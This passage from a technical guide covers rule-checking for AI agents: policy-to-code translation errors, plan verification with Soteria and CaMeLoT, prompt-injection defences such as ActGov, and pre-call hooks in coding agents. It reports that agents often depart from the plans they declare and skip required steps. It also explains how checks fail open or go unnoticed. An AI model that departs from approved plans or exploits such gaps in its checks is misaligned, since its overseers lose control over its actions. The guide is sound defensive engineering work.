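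The examples become tests. A model writes the guard, runs a type checker and the tests, and revises the code until everything passes or it reaches an attempt limit. Each test covers one rule and uses made-up results from the lookup tools. For example, a test might try to book three economy seats when only two are left.

Zwerdling and colleagues measured the steps separately on a simulated airline with 14 tools. With GPT-4o, 88 percent of the passages the system assigned to a tool belonged there, but it found only 77 percent of the passages it should have. They consider the missed passages the bigger problem, because an expert can delete a wrong passage more easily than notice a missing one. Performance also fell when they added irrelevant policies to the document.

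The guards were checked with 61 hand-written tests. Guards that GPT-4.1 wrote from a human's assignment of passages passed 82 percent on average, and guards written from the automatic assignment passed 75 percent. For the worst tool, the figure was 54 percent.

Even these imperfect guards helped the agent. On 22 tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids, the agent's success rate on a single attempt rose from 45 to 68.5 percent. The chance that all ten attempts at a task would succeed rose from 22.7 to 50 percent. Repeating the policy to the agent before each action raised the chance of ten successes to at most 27.3 percent. The experiment used 2025 models and one short policy. The guards also cannot detect when the agent fails to make a cancellation that the policy requires.

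IBM has released the method as a library called ToolGuard. Its documentation, *Policy adherence code generation for guarding AI agent tools*, lists separate reviews to check that each rule is unambiguous on its own and that a program can enforce it deterministically.

### Limiting what the model decides

A guard that reads the conversation still has to interpret ordinary language. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model only for that interpretation. It defends agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. The model answers fixed questions about a proposed call, such as whether an argument came from the user or from an untrusted source, by choosing from a short list. Ordinary code computes the facts that need no interpretation, such as whether an approval is still outstanding. A deterministic program then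 combines the model's answers with these facts and decides whether the call goes ahead.

A model also drafts the rules, using descriptions of the tools, records of normal tasks, and attacks that got through. Before deployment, the Z3 solver searches for any combination of facts in which the rules would allow something a stated safety requirement forbids. If it finds one, the rules go back for revision. Administrators review the final set.

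The solver's guarantee covers the rules but not the truth of the facts it is given. If the model mistakes an attacker's bank account number for one the user supplied, the payment can still pass the check even when the rules are correct.

On AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents often have to act on what they read, at most 0.7 percent of attacks succeeded with ActGov in place, compared with 3.6 to 11.1 percent without it. When there was no attack, ActGov reduced the share of tasks DeepSeek-v4-pro completed from 76.7 to 60 percent, but did not reduce Qwen3.6-flash's. Zhang and colleagues had developed these rules on other test cases from the same benchmark. When they used rules developed on a different benchmark, AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, but DeepSeek completed only 10 percent of its tasks. A team that adopts another team's rules may therefore get strong security results from an agent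 that completes few of its tasks.

### Errors that enter during translation

Translating a written policy into code can introduce errors other than ordinary bugs. A check may do what its author intended but still depart from the policy, and tests based on the author's understanding will then pass.

A missing clause is the hardest error to notice, because the system never reports a violation of a rule it does not contain. The NOMOS compiler produced candidate rules from only 6 of the 8 sections in an airline's policy and 8 of the 12 in a retailer's. A separate, hand-written set of rules later found 40 violations that the retail checks had let through, 21 of them under two clauses that the compiler never translated. The best defence is to go through the policy sentence by sentence and give each one a check, a named human reviewer, or a note explaining why it has neither.

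The compiler can translate a written instruction into a rule that cannot work. It turned an instruction to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. That included the two tools that perform authentication, so the agent could never have used any tool. Yu and colleagues catch such faults by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their arguments, which needs no model. When they switched off all of these comparisons in an experiment, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work. They had used a fairly small model, but a leading one made some of the same kinds of mistake.

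A rule can also be well formed and still mean the wrong thing. A telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiled rule blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is when the agent should send them. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying the rule over recordings of an agent running without any checks. In runs that had ended successfully, the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. A team with saved sessions can test any deterministic check this way before switching it on, although a successful session may contain a violation that nobody noticed.

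People make these mistakes too. The airline's policy says that "basic economy flights cannot be modified", but another clause lets those passengers change cabin if they keep their flights. Both the compiled rule and the hand-written rule that Yu and colleagues used for comparison blocked cabin changes, so comparing the two rule sets could not reveal the error. The researchers found the error by having a second model read the full policy alongside the blocked calls, then examining the disagreements.

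Tests alone appear to miss many translation errors. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) reports that an earlier system's five tests caught only 9.2 percent of the errors its developers planted in correct policies. In the newer system, the model fills in a small template, and a compiler with fixed rules builds the policy from it. The system also translates the policy back into prose for comparison with the original.

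*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and concludes that translation into formal rules is the bottleneck for the whole field. In one benchmark it cites, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its output was valid in 96.1 percent of cases but had the right meaning in only 24.8 percent. These percentages may not carry over to current systems, because GPT-4o is an old model and planning problems are not company policies. The gap still shows why a check that compiles needs further testing.

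The remaining kind of error is making an ambiguous rule look exact. The airline's policy tells the agent to obtain an explicit "yes" before it changes a booking. If the agent lists three changes and the customer says yes once, the policy does not specify whether that covers all three. Yu and colleagues' rules require a new "yes" for each change, and under that reading 66.3 percent of the changes made by an agent without checks broke the policy. The figure is 36.8 percent if one "yes" covers everything on the list. A program has to use one of these readings, and its verdicts look equally certain whichever it uses.

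Some translation tools described by Dantas and colleagues ask the user when a requirement is ambiguous, which reduces such errors but does not eliminate them. The question should go to whoever owns the policy. The bookshop's rule that the agent must "run the tests after its last edit" does not specify whether a failed run counts, or whether the agent must run all the tests again after correcting a typo in the documentation. Once the team has decided, it should change the written rule as well as the check. The agent works from the written rule, so if the two differ, the check will block it in ways it could not foresee.

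## Checking the plan before the first action

A team that has turned its rules into programs can first run them on the agent's plan, before the agent has changed anything. Rejecting a plan at this point usually wastes only the time it takes to write another. The protection an approved plan gives depends on how precisely it describes the actions and whether the agent carries out exactly those actions. Terraform, a tool for creating servers from text files, does well on both counts, so it is a good standard for judging agents.

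### The check on an infrastructure plan

Terraform can save its list of planned changes in a format that other programs can read. Each entry gives the type of a resource and the action, such as create, update or delete. The Open Policy Agent tutorial *Terraform* scores such a plan by how disruptive its changes would be. Creating a server adds 1 point and deleting one adds 10. Creating a group of servers that grows and shrinks with demand adds 10 points, and deleting one adds 100. The policy approves a plan automatically if it scores below 30 and doesn't change access permissions. A plan that creates one server and one group scores 11 and passes, while a plan that creates two more groups scores 31 and fails.

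The tutorial's permissions rule never blocks anything because it looks for resources whose type is exactly `aws_iam`, but Terraform's real types have longer names, such as `aws_iam_role`. Testing the rule on a plan that should fail would have exposed this.

In HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service, overriding a Sentinel check on one run does not carry over to the next, according to the company's *View policy enforcement results*. HCP Terraform can run Sentinel rules in two ways, and one of them lets a user with the right permission override "hard-mandatory" rules, which nobody is supposed to be able to override.

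Even Terraform's plans omit some values, such as a new server's network address, that the cloud provider assigns only when it creates the resource, so a rule about the address can't be checked at plan time. This may be one reason to run checks at several points. The newer framework that HashiCorp now recommends, described in its *Compare policy frameworks*, can evaluate rules from the initial setup until after the changes are in place.

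Terraform also protects against out-of-date plans. It records the existing infrastructure in numbered snapshots, and a saved plan includes the number of the snapshot it started from. According to a reply in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, Terraform compares that number with the latest snapshot's number before it applies the plan, and stops with that error if they differ. The number changes only when Terraform writes a new snapshot, so this comparison may miss a change someone makes by hand.

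Oracle proposes a similar arrangement for agents that manage cloud servers. If a user asks an agent to clean up unused machines, a program would convert each planned deletion into facts, such as whether the machine is in production and whether anyone has approved the change. It would then test those facts against the rules before the agent submits the request. The proposal is only a design, with no test results. It also assumes a plan made of structured operations, which most coding agents do not produce.

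### Plans that people read

Coding tools already give developers some chance to see the plan. Codex, for example, has a tool for stating one, and Replit promised a planning-only mode. Such a mode lets the developer settle the approach before the agent changes any files.

Reading plans is attractive partly because agents write more code than people can review. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly commits grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. It also cites research in which experienced developers controlled agents mainly by prompting them, approving their plans, and using tests or other validation.

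For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. Many drafted plans with the agent, questioned its choices and broke the work into small pieces they could test separately. Some wrote the most important lines of code themselves and put them in the plan.

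They found it hard to judge how much detail an agent needs. One developer gave the example of a journey from X to Y with a break at T. An agent given only this outline may build T in as a fixed stop, while an experienced programmer would add a setting for the length of the break. A person reading the plan can catch this kind of mistake, which probably breaks no written rule. In the bookshop, the developer would notice a plan that puts the new search on the staff's pages when it was meant for customers.

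Several of the developers interviewed also had the riskier habit of treating the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done, so reading it replaced some of their code review. One said he looked only at the plan and the end result and did not care what happened in between.

That shortcut works only if agents follow their plans. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested this with three open-weight models on several benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from software projects. The model wrote a plan, which an ordinary agent loop then received in its prompt. On the software tasks, only 12 to 25 percent of runs carried out the declared steps in order, depending on the model. The range was 13 to 26 percent for plans of four or five steps and 4 to 16 percent for plans of six or seven.

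This measure is strict because a run fails if a single step is missing or out of order, although extra actions between steps do not count against it. Some departures from the plan are sensible, such as when the agent finds that the bug is in a different file. Stronger models in purpose-built coding tools may do better. But a developer who approves a prose plan has little assurance that the agent will carry out its steps, or only those steps. When Oota and colleagues replaced the ordinary loop with programs that enforced the plan's structure, success on the software tasks rose from 36 to 44 percent.

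### Plans that a model judges

Some developers have a second model review the first one's plan. One developer quoted in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) has Claude write the plan and Codex criticise it, and the two exchange comments until they agree. *Adversarial Review* (2026) sets out standing instructions for a similar practice. A reviewer and a critic, both models, check the plan for problems such as poor security or code that is hard to test. The main agent may not write any code until all three agree. The finished code is then reviewed separately.

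Agreement between models can be misleading if they share a blind spot, and it is unclear how often this happens with plans. However, one of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed trusted a result more when two agents gave similar answers.

A model can also review changes to the plan. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes hooks for Codex that start several kinds of review. An ambiguity review looks for important choices that both the request and the plan leave open. An adjustment review checks whether later changes of approach need more testing or the user's approval. In five research tasks adapted from real problems, Codex told the user about the key issues only when these reviews were running. Five selected cases show that the method can work, but a team would also want to know how often the reviews raise needless questions.

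Better figures exist on the narrower question of whether a plan reaches its goal. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, compared a model's own judgement with a formal check. They used a simplified version of PlanBench, a set of planning problems that describe a starting situation, the possible actions, a goal and a proposed plan.

For the formal check, the model translated each problem and its plan into a state machine, which describes the possible situations and the steps between them. It also translated the goal into temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "this eventually becomes true". NuSMV, a model checker, then searched the state machine for a run that fails to meet the goal. For comparison, the same model read the plan and judged directly whether it was valid.

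| Model and method | Correct verdicts (percent) | No verdict (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, translation and model checker | 95.89 | 6.87 |
| GPT-5, direct judgement | 99.59 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, translation and model checker | 52.06 | 34.61 |
| GPT-4o, direct judgement | 80.37 | 0 |

The first column covers only plans that received a verdict. If a missing verdict counts as a mistake, the formal check with GPT-5 was right about 89 percent of the time. It also took three times as long as direct judgement.

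The model checker applies the logic exactly, but it checks a translation of the plan, which may differ from the plan itself. Ramani and colleagues found cases where GPT-5's translation passed even though it did not fully reflect the plan's meaning. Formal checking therefore added a source of error and still relied on the language model.

The result does not show that a model's judgement is good enough to enforce a company's policy. A PlanBench problem states everything that matters in a short text and contains nothing designed to mislead. An agent's plan may depend on a long policy, on records it has not looked up yet, or on a web page that an attacker wrote. Still, a team that wants a formal check would do better to have the agent write the plan in a form that a program can read than to translate it from prose.

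### A plan as a graph

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. Its system, from Princeton University and the data company Snowflake, has the agent write its plan in a small programming language. The system verifies the plan before the agent calls any tool, then checks the calls again as they happen. The survey by Dantas and colleagues had ranked enforcing safety over whole plans among the field's most important open problems.

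Soteria first needs rules and descriptions of the tools. A model drafts both from the policy document and the tools' documentation. People then correct the drafts, add what is missing, and check the policy clause by clause to confirm that every enforceable rule about changing data has a formal version. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 98 rules in total.

A tool's description is a contract with two parts. The precondition is what must be true of the inputs, for example that a payment is greater than zero. The postcondition is what will be true of the result, for example that the tool returns a confirmation number.

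A plan is a graph of states and transitions. Each state is a stage of the work, and each transition leads to another state, often through a tool call. A transition can have a guard, a condition that must be true before the agent may take that transition. Some end states mean the agent has completed the task, and others mean it cannot safely continue.

He and colleagues use an airline customer who wants to cancel reservation RES123. In their simplified policy, the agent must confirm that the customer has not yet flown any part of the trip, and the booking must be no more than 24 hours old. Suppose the agent writes this plan, shown here in shortened form:

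```
LOOKUP:       resv = Get-Resv(rid)              -> CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE:    hrs = Hours-Diff(resv.ts, time)   -> CHECK_RULES
CHECK_RULES:  if hrs <= 24                      -> DO_CANCEL
              else                              -> NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL:    Cancel-Resv(rid, reason)          -> DONE
```

The plan looks up the reservation, works out its age, and cancels it if it is recent enough. It never checks whether the customer has already flown.

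To verify the plan, Soteria works out what must be true at each state, starting at the top. Every tool call adds that tool's postcondition, and every guard adds its condition. At `DO_CANCEL`, for example, the reservation exists and `hrs` is at most 24. Where two paths meet, the facts from one path or the other must hold. Soteria then uses Dafny, an automatic program verifier, to try to prove three properties.

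**Every call is valid.** Everything true at a state (K) and the guard (g) must together imply the tool's precondition (P).

**The plan has no dead end.** It must be possible for K to be true, or the agent could never reach that state. K must also imply that at least one guard out of that state is true. `CHECK_RULES` passes because any number of hours is either at most 24 or more than 24. If the second guard were `hrs > 48`, the plan would get stuck on a booking made 30 hours ago.

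**The policy holds on every path.** The verifier keeps an imaginary log of the calls each path would make, with their order, inputs and results. It also tracks which earlier results went into each value, so a rule can require that a refund amount comes from the reservation record. The rule about flown trips becomes a statement about the log:

> For every cancellation c there is a flown-trip check d, where d comes before c, has the same reservation number, and returned true.

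Dafny tests this statement at each end state. The path to `NOT_PERMITTED` contains no cancellation, so the rule holds. On the path to `DONE`, the log contains a cancellation but no flown-trip check, so the proof fails. Soteria rejects the plan before the agent calls any tool and names the broken rule in its message to the planner. The rule also requires the check's result to be true, so the repaired plan needs both the check and a guard that allows the cancellation only if the result is true.

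The planner can try up to eight times. To make planning easier, Soteria stores verified plans for standard procedures, such as issuing a refund, and a larger plan can use one of these sub-plans as if it were a tool. With one model on the airline tasks, sub-plans reduced the median plan from 11 states to 8 and raised the share of plans that passed verification from 38 of 60 to 65 of 68.

If no attempt passes, the agent receives the best partly verified plan, with warnings about the rules the plan has not been proved to follow. Whether or not the plan is fully verified, the agent sees it as a list of remaining steps that gets shorter as results arrive, but it may still choose a different action. Soteria therefore also checks every proposed tool call alongside the calls already made, and blocks the call if it would break a rule. The agent can then follow the remaining steps instead.

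### How well Soteria worked

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks. τ²-bench supplied 164 customer-service tasks, 50 for airlines and 114 for retail. The other 43 came from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks such as editing documents and managing files. They ran each task once with each of four models.

They compared Soteria with an agent that had the written policy but no checks, and with three existing safeguards. NeMo Guardrails has a model judge each action, while AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts test actions against formal rules. None of the three verifies a plan first. A run counted as a success only if the agent completed the task without breaking any of the formal rules. Each cell gives Soteria's success rate in percent, followed by the best result among the four alternatives:

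| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88 / 56 | 90.4 / 46.5 | 18.6 / 11.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70 / 30 | 56.1 / 31.6 | 9.3 / 4.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 / 36 | 45.6 / 38.6 | 16.3 / 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60 / 50 | 35.1 / 20.2 | 11.6 / 2.3 |

Soteria broke no rules in any of these runs. The best alternative broke none in 93 percent of its runs.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because Soteria's monitor enforces the same rules that He and colleagues used for scoring. If a formal rule differs from the written policy, neither the monitor nor the score will detect it. The published rules seem to contain one such mismatch. The airline pays compensation of $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. But the formula as printed accepts either amount in either case, so an agent that paid $100 per passenger for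 a delay could still get full marks.

He and colleagues also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. Companies should improve their rules the same way. But the final rules drew on the test tasks, so a team writing rules for new work should expect more gaps.

The benchmarks' own scoring, which ignores rule violations, gives a more independent comparison. By that measure, Opus completed 64 percent of the airline tasks without checks and 88 percent with Soteria. On the retail tasks, its score rose from 53.5 to 90.4 percent. Without a plan, Opus often gathered all the information it needed for an exchange and then passed the customer to a human. Having the steps written out seems to have made it more likely to act. The improvement may come from having a plan at all as well as from verifying it.

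On Toolathlon, raw completion fell with Soteria from 30.2 to 18.6 percent of tasks for Claude Opus and from 16.3 to 9.3 percent for Claude Haiku. In most of the tasks completed without checks, the agent had broken a rule, such as one that requires it to list the folder before it writes a file. Whether Soteria was an improvement there depends on how much the team cares about those rules.

The size of the gains for GPT-5.4-mini is also somewhat uncertain. He and colleagues ran its airline tasks five more times, allowing three planning attempts instead of eight to save money. Soteria then averaged 50.8 percent success and AgentSpec 48 percent, with overlapping margins of error. The ten-point lead in the main table came from a single run that allowed eight attempts.

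To find out which parts of the system mattered, they added them one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: runs without violations / successes (percent) | Gemini 3 Flash: runs without violations / successes (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 74 / 44 | 54 / 32 |
| Verification added | 80 / 46 | 56 / 32 |
| Sub-plans added | 80 / 50 | 58 / 38 |
| Monitor added | 100 / 60 | 100 / 62 |

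Across 50 tasks, verification added three violation-free runs for GPT-5.4-mini and one for Gemini. With the monitor, all runs by both models were free of violations. This fits Oota and colleagues' finding, since even a correct plan does little to prevent violations if the agent can depart from it.

The experiment does not test the monitor with an unverified plan, so it cannot show how much verification adds once a monitor is in place. AgentSpec is the nearest substitute, but it is a different monitor and does not give the agent a plan. For a team with time to build only plan verification or the monitor, these results favour the monitor.

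Verification also made conversations more expensive, because Soteria writes a new plan after each customer message. It raised the average cost of an airline task from $0.32 to about $0.80 with Opus, and from $0.03 to $0.13 with GPT-5.4-mini. On Toolathlon, where each task needs only one plan, the cost with Opus fell from $0.97 to $0.43. Most coding requests are closer to Toolathlon tasks, although developers also change their minds partway through.

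### Obligations

Checking a plan may be most useful because it can reveal a missing action. One Toolathlon rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. The agent breaks this rule only by finishing without the read, so a gate has no call to block. In one unchecked run, Gemini looked up some experimental results, wrote them to a file and stopped. A gate could have blocked the write because the agent had not listed the folder or read any file first, but it could not have detected that the agent would skip the read.

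A plan includes the later steps, so a program can check whether a required one is missing. Soteria checks this at every end state and rejects a plan if any path writes a file and ends without reading it back. The agent may still skip a planned step, so the monitor also checks for unmet obligations when the task finishes. That final check would find the omission even without a plan, but only after the agent had done the rest of the work.

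*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on rules of this kind. It extends CaMeL, a Google DeepMind defence against prompt injection. In CaMeL, a model writes the whole plan as a restricted Python program before it sees any untrusted data. CaMeLoT converts this program into a state machine and uses a model checker to test it against the rules before any tool runs. If a rule fails, the checker produces a path that breaks it, and the model uses that path to guide its repair of the plan.

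Their main example is a security team's agent that investigates alerts and can cut a computer off from the network. One rule requires that the agent eventually resolves any ticket it opens or passes it to a specialist team:

> AG(create_ticket ⇒ AF(resolve ∨ escalate))

AG means "at every point on every path", and AF means "on every path from here, eventually". After opening a ticket, the agent may investigate for any length of time, but on every path it must eventually close the ticket or hand it on.

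Nikolaou and colleagues took a safe plan and made seven versions that each broke a different rule. CaMeLoT rejected all seven. A simplified version of CaMeL, which judges each call separately, caught only one. The researchers had chosen most of the rules because CaMeL could not express them, so the comparison shows that the two methods differ in what they can check, but not how often this matters in practice. In another test, the user claimed to be short of time and told the agent to skip the approval. The model wrote a plan that skipped it, and CaMeLoT rejected the plan.

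A program could check 22 of CaMeL's 28 existing rules from the plan alone. The other six depend on facts that exist only when the agent acts, such as who can read a shared file at that moment, so CaMeL still checks those six during the run.

CaMeL's plan is a Python program run by an interpreter, so the plan that passes the check is also the plan that runs, much as with Terraform. An agent that only reads its plan can depart from it, though it also has more room to improvise.

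Both systems have trouble with loops. A coding agent constantly edits code, runs the tests, reads the failures and edits again, without knowing in advance how many rounds it will need. CaMeLoT accepts simple loops but treats them as if they could run any number of times, so it may block a safe plan. Soteria rejects any plan that returns to an earlier state. To use Soteria for the bookshop's search endpoint, the team would have to allow a fixed number of repair rounds in the plan or have the agent write a new plan after each failed test.

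### When the plan goes out of date

An agent writes its plan before seeing most of the tool results, so some of its assumptions will be wrong. A good plan has branches for results the agent can foresee, such as a booking that is too old to cancel. Results that no branch covers are harder to handle. Suppose the bookshop's agent plans to add search by editing two files, and the developer approves. The agent then discovers that the catalogue keeps titles and subtitles in separate tables, and decides it needs a new combined column. Adding the column would change the database's structure, which requires an approval the developer hasn't given.

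If a tool returns something that contradicts its postcondition, Soteria's monitor ends the run, because the proof relied on that postcondition. A result can also satisfy the contract but make the plan useless, in which case the agent has to improvise under the monitor's control or write a new plan.

Soteria also has a strict mode that allows only the steps in a fully verified plan. In an example from He and colleagues, a customer wants to cancel one reservation and also asks about a second. Looking up the second reservation is harmless, and the normal mode allows it, but strict mode blocks it because the plan does not include that step. Strict mode makes more sense when an unplanned action could do serious damage and a delay would not.

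A coding team can copy Terraform's protection against stale plans. When the agent submits a plan, the harness can record the current Git commit and a hash of each file the plan relies on. If a colleague changes one of those files before the agent starts, the harness requires a new plan. Giving the agent read-only tools to read the relevant code before it plans would also prevent many surprises at little risk. The bookshop's agent might then have found the separate tables before the developer approved anything.

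The bookshop could probably check the plan with a short program instead of a theorem prover. Its harness could require the plan as a list of files to edit and commands to run. The program could reject a plan that alters a table without approval or has no test run after the last edit. The developer would then read the list to decide whether it describes the right feature. If the agent later proposes an edit or command that isn't on the list, the harness can ask for a revised plan and run the same program on it.

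## Placing a check in front of each tool call

An agent with an approved plan may still propose a step that isn't in it, so a team also needs to check each tool call. Most coding agents let a team do this with hooks.

### From request to verdict

Suppose the bookshop's agent requests a shell command that adds the combined column for its separate title and subtitle tables. The harness pauses, finds the hooks that the team has set up for the shell tool, and starts the team's script with a description of the call. In the format that GitHub documents for Copilot CLI, its coding agent for the terminal, that description would look like this:

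```json
{
  "sessionId": "bookshop-search",
  "timestamp": 1796464800000,
  "cwd": "/home/dev/bookshop",
  "toolName": "bash",
  "toolArgs": "{\"command\": \"psql catalogue -c 'ALTER TABLE titles ADD COLUMN full_title text'\"}"
}
```

`cwd` is the current folder. `toolArgs` holds the arguments as a JSON string, so the script has to parse it before it can read the command.

The script finds `ALTER TABLE` in the command, which means the command would change the database's structure. It then searches the team's approval log for this statement, finds nothing, and prints a refusal:

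```json
{
  "permissionDecision": "deny",
  "permissionDecisionReason": "Changing the database's structure needs the developer's approval, and there is none on record. Use the existing tables if you can, or ask the developer to approve this exact statement."
}
```

Copilot drops the call and gives the model the reason, so the model can write a query that joins the two tables. If the script had returned `ask`, Copilot would have asked the developer instead. The team might still prefer a refusal for overnight sessions, when a question would wait until morning.

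If a script finishes without printing anything, Copilot and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, both fall back on their usual permission rules. If several hooks match a call, Claude Code runs them in parallel and follows the strictest answer. According to Crosley in *Claude Code Hooks Explained*, a hook's refusal holds even when the developer has switched off permission prompts, but its approval can't override a rule in the settings that forbids the call.

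### Hook support in the main coding agents

The main coding agents differ in which verdicts they accept and in what they do when a hook fails. This comparison uses documentation from the agents' makers: Anthropic, GitHub, OpenAI (*Hooks*), Cursor (*Hooks*) and Google (*Hooks reference*). Only the information on what Codex does after a failure comes from elsewhere, a blog post by Vaughan (*Codex CLI Hooks*, 2026).

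| Coding agent | Date of documentation | Verdicts before a tool call | If the hook script fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | November 2026 | allow, ask, deny, defer | The usual permission rules apply, unless the team sets `onFailure` to `block` |
| Copilot CLI | August 2026 | allow, ask, deny | Copilot refuses the call after a crash, but applies the usual permission rules after a timeout |
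| Codex | May 2026 | deny, or allow with changed arguments | The call goes ahead |
| Cursor | September 2026 | allow, deny | The call goes ahead, unless the team sets `failClosed` |
| Gemini CLI | August 2026 | allow, deny | The call goes ahead with a warning |

The `ask` verdict is the hardest to carry from one agent to another, because an agent may refuse the call or run it without asking. If a script returns `ask` for any command that alters a table, Copilot CLI asks the developer, but Copilot's cloud agent refuses the call because nobody is there to answer. As of May, Codex marked the hook as failed and ran the command. Cursor's general hook accepts `ask` but doesn't enforce it. Cursor's documentation also lists `ask` for a separate shell hook, but according to an undated reply in the forum thread *beforeShellExecution returns permission*, only `deny` works there, which is a known bug.

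Codex has a second kind of hook that runs when Codex is about to ask the developer for approval. This hook can answer for the developer, but it can't make Codex ask when it otherwise wouldn't. Since May, Codex has also added background hooks, which suit logging because the agent doesn't wait for them to finish (Vaughan, 2026, *Async Hooks and MCP Tool Hooks in Codex CLI v0.148.0*).

Agentic Software Engineering, an online guide, warns that a project has to maintain a separate version of its hooks for each coding agent. Copilot CLI and Cursor avoid some of this work because they can load hooks written for Claude Code. But a shared script may still behave differently in different agents. Exit code 1, the usual sign of an error, blocks the call in Copilot CLI but normally lets it through in Claude Code. All five agents treat exit code 2 as a refusal, so a portable script should use that code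 to block a call.

### When the check itself breaks

If a check breaks, it fails open when the tool call still goes ahead and fails closed when the call is stopped. The sample script in GitHub's *Using hooks with Copilot CLI for predictable, policy-compliant execution* includes a test rule that blocks a harmless command, but as printed, the rule calls the script's `deny` function before it is defined, so the script would stop with an error. Copilot would block the command because of the error, so the test would seem to work, but the agent would never get the intended explanation. With Claude Code's default settings, the same kind of error would let the command run. The sample also deliberately allows any call whose arguments it can't read, and only logs the problem.

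Failing open lets people keep working when a hook fails. GitHub fails open on every timeout, even for hooks that an administrator installed as policy, so that a slow or unreachable hook does not silently block work. If every hook in a company fails closed and depends on one policy server, an outage of that server stops every agent. When a hook fails open, Claude Code and Copilot still apply their usual permission rules to the call. Those rules may prompt the developer for approval, but they offer little protection if the developer has switched prompts off.

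A broken check can go unnoticed. Anthropic says a hook with a mistyped path never runs, and advises watching for an error notice the first time the hook should run. Cursor recommends that security-critical hooks on outside tools fail closed, meaning the call is blocked if the hook fails. When a hook fails in Mistral's coding tool, the tool gives a warning by default and blocks the call only if the team sets `strict = true`.

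The choice can differ for each rule. If a check times out once in 1,000 calls, failing closed stops an allowed call in about one of every five sessions of 200 calls. Those interruptions are worth accepting to protect a database, but not to check the layout of a file. Either way, the team should break the check on purpose before relying on it. Anthropic suggests setting `onFailure` to `block`, leaving the script missing, and asking Claude Code to run `ls`, a harmless command that lists files. Claude Code should refuse to run the command.

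### What a refusal should tell the agent

A refusal without a reason gives the model no information about what was wrong, so the model may respond with several versions of the same call. Google and GitHub both require a reason with every refusal. Google's Gemini CLI passes the reason to the model as a tool error, so the model can respond or try again. Cursor has separate fields for messages to the agent and to the user.

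A useful reason also makes false blocks less disruptive. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which a model approves or blocks calls in place of the developer. Each refusal goes back to the agent with its reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block, so a false block usually leads to just one retry. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and turns to the developer.

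A short refusal makes more sense when the call suggests that an attacker is directing the agent, because a detailed explanation could help the attacker. Otherwise, the refusal should state the rule and an acceptable alternative.

A hook can also correct a call by changing its arguments, which all five agents allow. In Cursor's example, a hook replaces `npm install` with `npm ci`, which installs the exact versions in the project's lock file. But another check may have evaluated the original command instead of the corrected one. For this reason, Claude Code's auto mode can refuse a call that a hook changed after the model reviewed it.

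### Hooks, gateways and the operating system

Many of an agent's tools run on separate servers, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting to them. A server sends the agent's software a list of its tools, with a description and the expected arguments for each. The model uses the descriptions to choose a tool, the software sends the request, and the server carries it out. In an April 2026 post, Microsoft pointed out that the protocol has no built-in step for checking whether an agent is allowed to make a particular call.

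Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source project then in public preview, adds a gateway between the agent's software and the tool servers. The gateway scans the tool descriptions for hidden instructions before the model reads them. It then checks each call against rules written in YAML, Rego or Cedar, and inspects the server's response. In Microsoft's own measurements, evaluating a typical set of rules took less than a millisecond, which is negligible compared with the model's response time. As of April, the toolkit evaluated each call separately, so it couldn't stop a harmful sequence of individually allowed calls.

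A gateway lets a company apply one set of rules to every agent that connects through it, whoever made the agent. But it usually has less context than a hook. A harness can give its hooks the session transcript, while a gateway receives the user's request only if something sends it. The gateway also can't control tools that run inside the harness, such as file edits.

Prempti, an experimental project that CNCF describes, runs a hook before each tool call and passes the details to Falco, a separate, established program for detecting suspicious activity on servers. Falco tests the call against its rules, and Prempti returns a verdict of allow, deny or ask to the agent. By default, Prempti asks the developer about files outside the project folder and denies access to places that hold passwords and keys. CNCF recommends starting in a monitoring mode, which records the verdicts without enforcing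 them, and adjusting the rules after a few sessions.

Prempti checks the call as the agent states it and does not track what the command does inside the operating system. The main trade-off in placing a check is between seeing the stated call and seeing the system activity it causes. When the bookshop's agent runs the test suite, a hook receives only a short command such as `npm test`. The operating system can record every file the tests open and every server they contact, but at that level a database connection looks much the same whether the tests are reading titles or clearing the table.

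| Where the check runs | What it can base a verdict on | Which actions it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Hook in the harness | Tool name, arguments, and often the session so far | Calls that the harness passes to hooks |
| Gateway before tool servers | Tool name, arguments, and the agent's identity | Calls to the servers behind the gateway |
| Operating system | Processes, files and network addresses | Everything done by the processes under its control |

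A control can judge only the actions that pass through it, so OpenAI calls Codex's hook a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary, and CNCF presents Prempti as a complement to sandboxing. Sandboxing has drawbacks too. Someone has to configure each new capability, and Anthropic notes that anything needing the network or the host machine breaks the isolation.

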